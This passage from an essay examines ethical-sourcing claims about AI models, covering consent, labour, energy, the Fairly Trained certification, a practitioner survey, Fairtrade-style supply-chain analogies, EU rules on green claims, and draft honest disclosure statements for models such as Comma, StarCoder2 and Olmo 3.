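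Compensation is hard to arrange because nobody runs a fund for everyone whose work went into Qwen. The developer could give the $50 to a data workers' association or to a free software project, which would help some of the people affected. Barry and Wiens accept working to reform the practice as an alternative, and the Vatican also asks for this in its guidance. For model training, working for reform seems the best of the four responses, because paying for code already used doesn't stop a company from taking more. The developer could campaign for rules on data workers' pay, or help a project such as the Common Pile. None of the arguments establishes how much effort is enough, although posting one complaint a year is probably too little.

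### Do the duties differ for open and closed models?

Paying for a closed model can help fund the next round of training, which may make the customer complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense. Someone who uses a private copy of an open model has only the duties that come from benefiting, but in one respect those duties are larger. Suppose that Claude and Qwen are each worth $600 a year to a developer, and that a Claude subscription costs $240 while Qwen is free. The Claude user is $360 better off and the Qwen user $600, so the Qwen user may have more to give up. This is not a reason to prefer Claude, because the $240 goes to the company, not to the people it may have wronged.

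A closed model's maker may also have settled some of the claims against it. If Anthropic's settlement fully compensated the authors whose books the company had pirated, people who use Claude owe those authors nothing more. Users of an open model trained on the same pirated books would still owe them something if its maker had paid nothing.

Fully open models make the duties easier to carry out. Users of Olmo 3, unlike users of Claude or Qwen, can find out which repositories the code in its training data came from, and credit or support the maintainers. But not knowing the sources is a poor excuse for neglecting the duties. Barry and Wiens hold that someone who merely suspects a gift has a bad history cannot later defend keeping it by citing plans that depend on it.

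## What can an ethical-sourcing claim about an open model honestly say?

The maker of an open model can honestly claim good practice on a particular issue, such as labour, data or environmental impact, if it says which parts of the model's production the claim covers. Very few makers can honestly call a whole model "ethical", partly because people disagree about what the word includes. Most ethical-sourcing claims that makers publish today are about copyright.

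### Vegan models and a certificate

Willison (2024), in *Fairly Trained launches certification for generative AI models that respect creators’ rights*, calls models whose makers avoided unlicensed copyrighted data "vegan models". The comparison with food is a good one, since a shopper can't tell from a vegan label what the farmworkers earned. Willison had earlier used "AI vegan" for people with ethical objections to these tools. Mill (2022), in *week of aug 22 2022*, disliked that phrase because it makes the objections easy to ignore.

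Few models are trained only on ethically sourced data. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox, a tiny chatbot, on 28,035 Victorian books and promised "no training inputs from after 1899". The books alone did not teach it to hold a conversation, so Venturella also trained it on conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, thinks this weakens the promise.

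The makers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, had the same difficulty. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) counts the base model as vegan but not the chat model, which two Claude models helped to train. Even the base model's text is out of copyright only under American rules. Agatha Christie's first novel, from 1920, is free to use in the United States but remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046.

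Fairly Trained, a nonprofit led by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, offers a *Licensed Model Certification*. To qualify, all of a model's training data must be openly licensed, in the public domain worldwide, owned by the developer, or supplied for training under a contract with someone who holds the rights. The developer must also check suppliers' rights and keep records. Any other model the developer uses, including one that generates synthetic data, must meet the same rules, so Mr. Chatterbox would not qualify. The certification mainly excludes models whose developers rely on fair use.

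Applicants for Fairly Trained certification answer questions in writing and pay between $650 and $6,500 in the first year, depending on their revenue. The requirements don't mention energy or data workers, and they don't require model makers to pay or credit authors. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* argues that authors who must be asked for consent can bargain for payment and credit. But consent from a record label or an image library is enough, so the people who made the work may never get to bargain.

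In December 2025 Fairly Trained listed 13 certificate holders, one fewer than it had announced by March 2024. The list included no coding assistants. Twelve of the holders work on music, sound or voices, and the other is KL3M, a family of language models for business use from the company 273 Ventures. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a formal procedure for deciding what data to include, and presents the resulting data, including a set of 579.8 billion tokens.

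Other makers use broader words that nobody checks. Langlais and colleagues call Common Corpus a collection of "ethical data" in their subtitle, but their abstract discusses only copyright, licences and data security. In June 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 and said it had trained the model on "clean and commercially licensed data", without distilling other companies' models. Willison, in *68 posts tagged “training-data”*, welcomed the announcement before reading in the technical paper that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, with more from Common Crawl. "Clean" could mean almost anything, but the statement about distillation is specific enough to test and may well be true.

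### What people expect "ethically sourced" to cover

In *Defining Ethically Sourced Code Generation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to define ethical sourcing for coding models. They read 803 papers, found 71 relevant, and drew ten dimensions from those 71. These include consent, intellectual property, labour rights, environmental sustainability and, less obviously, respect for religion and culture. They then surveyed 32 practitioners, whose answers led them to add an eleventh dimension, code quality.

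When asked whether any existing coding model qualified, 68.8% of respondents said no, another 21.9% thought some models partly did, and two people said yes. Respondents named StarCoder and OLMo 2 as qualifying, and one person, who had opted out of The Stack, wrote that OLMo 2 "doesn't use data without consent". Xu and colleagues point out that OLMo 2's makers also used The Stack, which relies on opt-outs. If someone who knew enough to opt out can misunderstand what a model's makers did, a one-word label is likely to mislead many others.

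Before the survey, 46.9% of respondents had overlooked labour rights. Respondents also disagreed about "contamination", meaning material that falls short of the standard. While 53.1% would accept automatically generated content, 31.3% would accept no contamination. A maker who trains a model on synthetic data and calls it ethically sourced will therefore satisfy some respondents and mislead others.

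The percentages shouldn't be taken as the views of programmers in general. The survey had 32 respondents, so the 68.8% is 22 people. Twenty-one of the 32 were researchers and only five were software developers. Many invitations went to people who had published papers on language models and ethics, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a low response rate and self-selection may have skewed the results. They also slightly overstate one finding in their summary, writing that most respondents would accept at most a 10% loss of accuracy, when only 14 of the 32 set the limit at 10% or lower.

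The six respondents who had opted out of The Stack had direct experience of the problem, and three of them called for opt-in consent. One would require it even for MIT-licensed code that its author had released before language models became widespread. None of the models discussed here, including Comma v0.1, meets that standard.

### What happened in older supply chains

Sellers of food and clothing have made claims like these for decades. Xu and colleagues borrow their idea of contamination from halal certification, which requires ingredients to come from approved suppliers and be kept apart from everything else. Palm oil traders call this segregation. The cheaper alternative is mass balance, which lets a factory mix certified and ordinary goods as long as it doesn't sell more as certified than it bought. If a chocolate maker mixes 100 tonnes of certified cocoa with 300 tonnes of ordinary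 cocoa, it can label a quarter of its chocolate as certified. A labelled bar may contain no certified cocoa, although farmers did sell 100 tonnes on the better terms. Fairtrade allows this for cocoa, tea, sugar and fruit juice.

Mass balance is reasonable when units are interchangeable, as they may be for renewable electricity if the purchase leads someone to generate more of it. One programmer's consent can't replace another's. If a maker trains a model on code from 100 programmers who agreed and 300 who didn't, it still lacks the consent of the 300, and nobody can later separate the model's weights into a permitted quarter and the rest. A claim about permission therefore requires the maker to segregate the training data before training starts, and requires the same for any model that writes synthetic data.

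Certification can improve some people's working lives without improving others'. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn found that Fair Trade coffee certification in Costa Rica raised the incomes of farm owners, but not those of unskilled hired workers. A 2014 study of Ethiopia and Uganda from SOAS in London found that wage workers in areas with Fairtrade producers were often paid less than those in comparable areas without them. Fairtrade made the serious objection that the researchers had compared small farms with large commercial estates. Still, both studies suggest that a scheme can help the people it deals with directly while doing little for the people they employ. An AI company could similarly pay its own annotators well and know nothing about its subcontractors' staff.

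Audits can also fail badly. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, weeks after the factory had received SA8000, a well-known certificate for working conditions. A common weakness is that the inspected business chooses and pays the inspector. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

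This is encouraging for anyone who wants outside checks on data work or energy use, but those checks require inspectors who can see the evidence for themselves. Fairly Trained relies mainly on what applicants write and expects them to report later changes in their practices. That is probably adequate for a small music company with a few contracts, but it would be weak evidence about a company that hires thousands of annotators through several contractors.

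### What consumer law forbids

Consumer law already deals with vague environmental claims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) required member states to apply new rules from 27 September 2026. In advertising to consumers, a business may not:

- call a product "green", "climate friendly" or something similar without a clear explanation alongside, unless the product has officially recognised excellent environmental performance
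- make an environmental claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part
- claim that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because the business paid for offsets, which are emission cuts somewhere else
- display a sustainability label that has neither a proper certification scheme nor a public authority behind it
- advertise as special something that the law requires of every product of that kind.

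The last rule could affect a company that boasts of respecting European copyright opt-outs, since the AI Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with them.

The rules cover labour and data in less detail. They don't ban vague claims about social matters such as wages outright, but authorities can act case by case against claims that mislead consumers. Sustainability labels, however, include marks that promote a product's social characteristics, and the directive counts "ethical commitments" among these. A badge showing that authors agreed to training on their work might therefore count as a sustainability label. If it did, Fairly Trained would probably have to change its procedure, because it reviews applications itself. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), the body that monitors compliance must be legally separate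 from the scheme's owner.

Many free model releases fall outside these rules, which cover what businesses tell consumers when promoting, selling or supplying a product. A programmer choosing a model for work is not a consumer, though member states may choose to protect business customers too. A university that posts weights for other researchers is probably not engaged in commerce. But a company that gives away a model and advertises its chatbot to the public as "climate neutral" is still making a commercial claim. A product's name can also count as a claim.

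Enforcement may also be uneven for a while. Sandrin-Deforge (2026), in *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims*, reports that the Commission began proceedings in May against 20 member states for missing the deadline to write the directive into national law. So the law will stop some of the worst advertising, but developers mostly have to judge a model's documentation for themselves.

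### A test for claims

These cases suggest five things to look for in an ethical-sourcing claim:

1. **The cost.** Does the claim concern data, labour or the environment, and which part of it? Consent and payment are separate matters, as are carbon and water.
2. **The stages and ancestor models.** Does it include post-training, failed experiments, and the models that wrote, ranked or filtered the training data?
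3. **The evidence.** Can outsiders see the dataset, the pay rates or the energy measurements?
4. **The checker.** Did anyone besides the maker examine the evidence, and who paid them?
5. **The unknowns.** What could the maker not find out?

The test is whether a maker is honest about each cost, so a model with a large carbon footprint can pass if its maker reports the footprint properly.

**"Ethically trained"** fails on the first point. Going by Xu and colleagues' survey, it could mean any of eleven things. Venturella could instead say that Mr. Chatterbox learned to write from out-of-copyright British books and to converse from examples by two closed models, whose training data is not public. That is less catchy, but readers could judge the model by their own standards.

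A "carbon neutral" claim usually fails because it covers only part of a model's emissions. If Ai2 had bought offsets for the 647 tonnes emitted by Olmo 3's final training runs, the other 3,604 tonnes in the model's published total would remain, as would all emissions from users running it. Meta's market-based figure of zero for Llama 3.1 reflects only its contracts for renewable electricity. These contracts are not offsets, so the European ban on offset claims may not apply to them, but calling Llama 3.1 a "zero-emission model" on that basis would still mislead. A supportable claim would give the electricity used, the location-based emissions and a list of what the figures leave out.

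**"Trained only on permissive code"** looks much more precise, but makers can't be sure of the "only", because the software they use to identify licences makes mistakes. If a maker checks 1,000 randomly chosen files by hand and finds 20 with the wrong licence, the best estimate is that 2% of all the files are mislabelled, or about 6 million in a training set the size of the first StarCoder's. Even if the maker found no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 900,000 files. The maker could honestly say that it kept only files its software labelled as permissive, and publish the result of the hand check. It should also say whether the claim covers the documentation, web pages and synthetic examples in the training data, because few readers would guess that a claim about code leaves those out.

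### What could the makers of particular models say?

The statements below are drafts that the evidence in earlier sections would support. Each covers only the costs it names.

For **Comma v0.1**, the strongest claim is about data:

> The makers trained this model on text that they believe is in the public domain or openly licensed, and published the dataset so that others can check it. They did not ask each author for permission, and some mislabelled work probably remains. They used no text written by language models, but OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech in the dataset, and Whisper's training data is not public.

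Common Pile's *Comma v0.1 Artifacts* (2025) gives a shorter description, "trained on public domain and openly licensed text", which is a fair summary. The exceptions belong in the model's documentation, where developers who care about them will look.

For **StarCoder2**, a claim about permission would have to be modest, but its makers can say something unusual about labour:

The code came from public GitHub repositories whose files had a permissive licence or no licence. BigCode removed the repositories of 91 users and organisations who objected in time. Crowd-workers labelled the data for its privacy filter at a set rate of $7.30 an hour. They worked in countries where that bought at least as much as $16.50 in the United States.

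BigCode couldn't truthfully describe its training data as permissively licensed code, because some of the files have no licence. The wage claim covers only the people who labelled personal information for the filter.

Ai2 can say most about energy, so a statement for **Olmo 3** might read:

> Developing this model used about 12.3 GWh of electricity and caused about 4,251 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions. These figures are partly measured and partly estimated. They include experiments and generating synthetic data, but exclude training the Alibaba and OpenAI models that supplied some of the training examples. Ai2 published the training data, but most of the people who wrote it were not asked.

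A claim about code or labour would have to make the same exception for those other models.

The Swiss team behind **Apertus** has a good claim about opt-outs. For version 1.0, it could say:

The team checked the robots.txt files of the largest web domains in January 2025. If a file barred AI crawlers, the team removed the blocked pages, including copies from as far back as 2013. It used pages from sites whose files were unavailable. Pretraining used an estimated 5 GWh of electricity, on a computer powered by hydropower.

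A claim about version 1.5 would need another sentence about sites that opted out after version 1.0 was trained. "Respects opt-outs" would be a fair headline for either version if the details followed, but "Trained with consent" would not, because the team treated silence as permission.

Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is a more **typical open-weight model**. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's training data documentation. It discloses that the data included public-domain material, material that may be protected, content from the open internet and datasets from third parties. An honest statement would be short:

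> Anyone may download and use the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Some of the training data may be copyrighted, and the maker has not published a list of its sources.

Developers who say that a model has an open licence, but that they don't know how the company made it, are not making an ethical-sourcing claim. They can still make true statements about their own conduct, such as how much electricity their laptop used, but they shouldn't present those as facts about how the company made the model.

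### Do strict standards punish makers who disclose?

Willison could refute Microsoft's claim only because Microsoft's technical paper described the crawl. Comma's makers could face similar criticism. Outsiders know they used Whisper because they reported it, and on a strict reading of Fairly Trained's rules, that use would disqualify the model. If critics examine every detail that open projects publish but ignore closed projects, companies have good reason to publish less.

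Some disclosure rules also require more than anyone can know. In an article on a Californian bill, collected under Techdirt's *ai training* tag, Joe Mullin argues that developers could not list every registered copyrighted work in their training data. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of these works, and software companies can register code without making it public. Mullin expects such a rule to favour the largest companies. This is a strong argument against requiring complete lists, but it doesn't apply to more general descriptions. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) describes a law that instead requires 12 categories of information, including data sources and intellectual property status.

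The best reply to the worry about punishment is that readers should draw conclusions from silence too. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this can push sellers to disclose. Suppose four makers have permission for 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their data, and developers assume any silent maker is average. At first the assumed figure is 50%, so the makers with 80% and 60% gain by publishing. The average of the two silent makers is now 30%, so the maker with 40% gains by publishing too. Developers can then work out that the last maker has 20%.

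The argument assumes that disclosure can't hurt a maker, but one who admits to using protected work may be sued. If that risk is as bad for each maker as losing 15 points, the makers with 80% and 60% still publish, but the one with 40% does better by staying silent. The argument also assumes that developers notice when a maker has said nothing, and two of Xu and colleagues' respondents said they didn't care about sources as long as the code worked. Pressure from readers will therefore help get the better makers to disclose but have much less effect on the worst ones, for whom a legal duty to disclose is more promising.

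Standards can also be strict about accuracy while allowing partial certification. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* describes a badge for products that combine several models. A company can have one model certified, but must tell users which parts of the product the certificate doesn't cover. The first two holders were audio companies. A similar badge for language models could certify Comma's text and list the Whisper transcripts as an exception, so Comma's makers would lose very little by having disclosed them.
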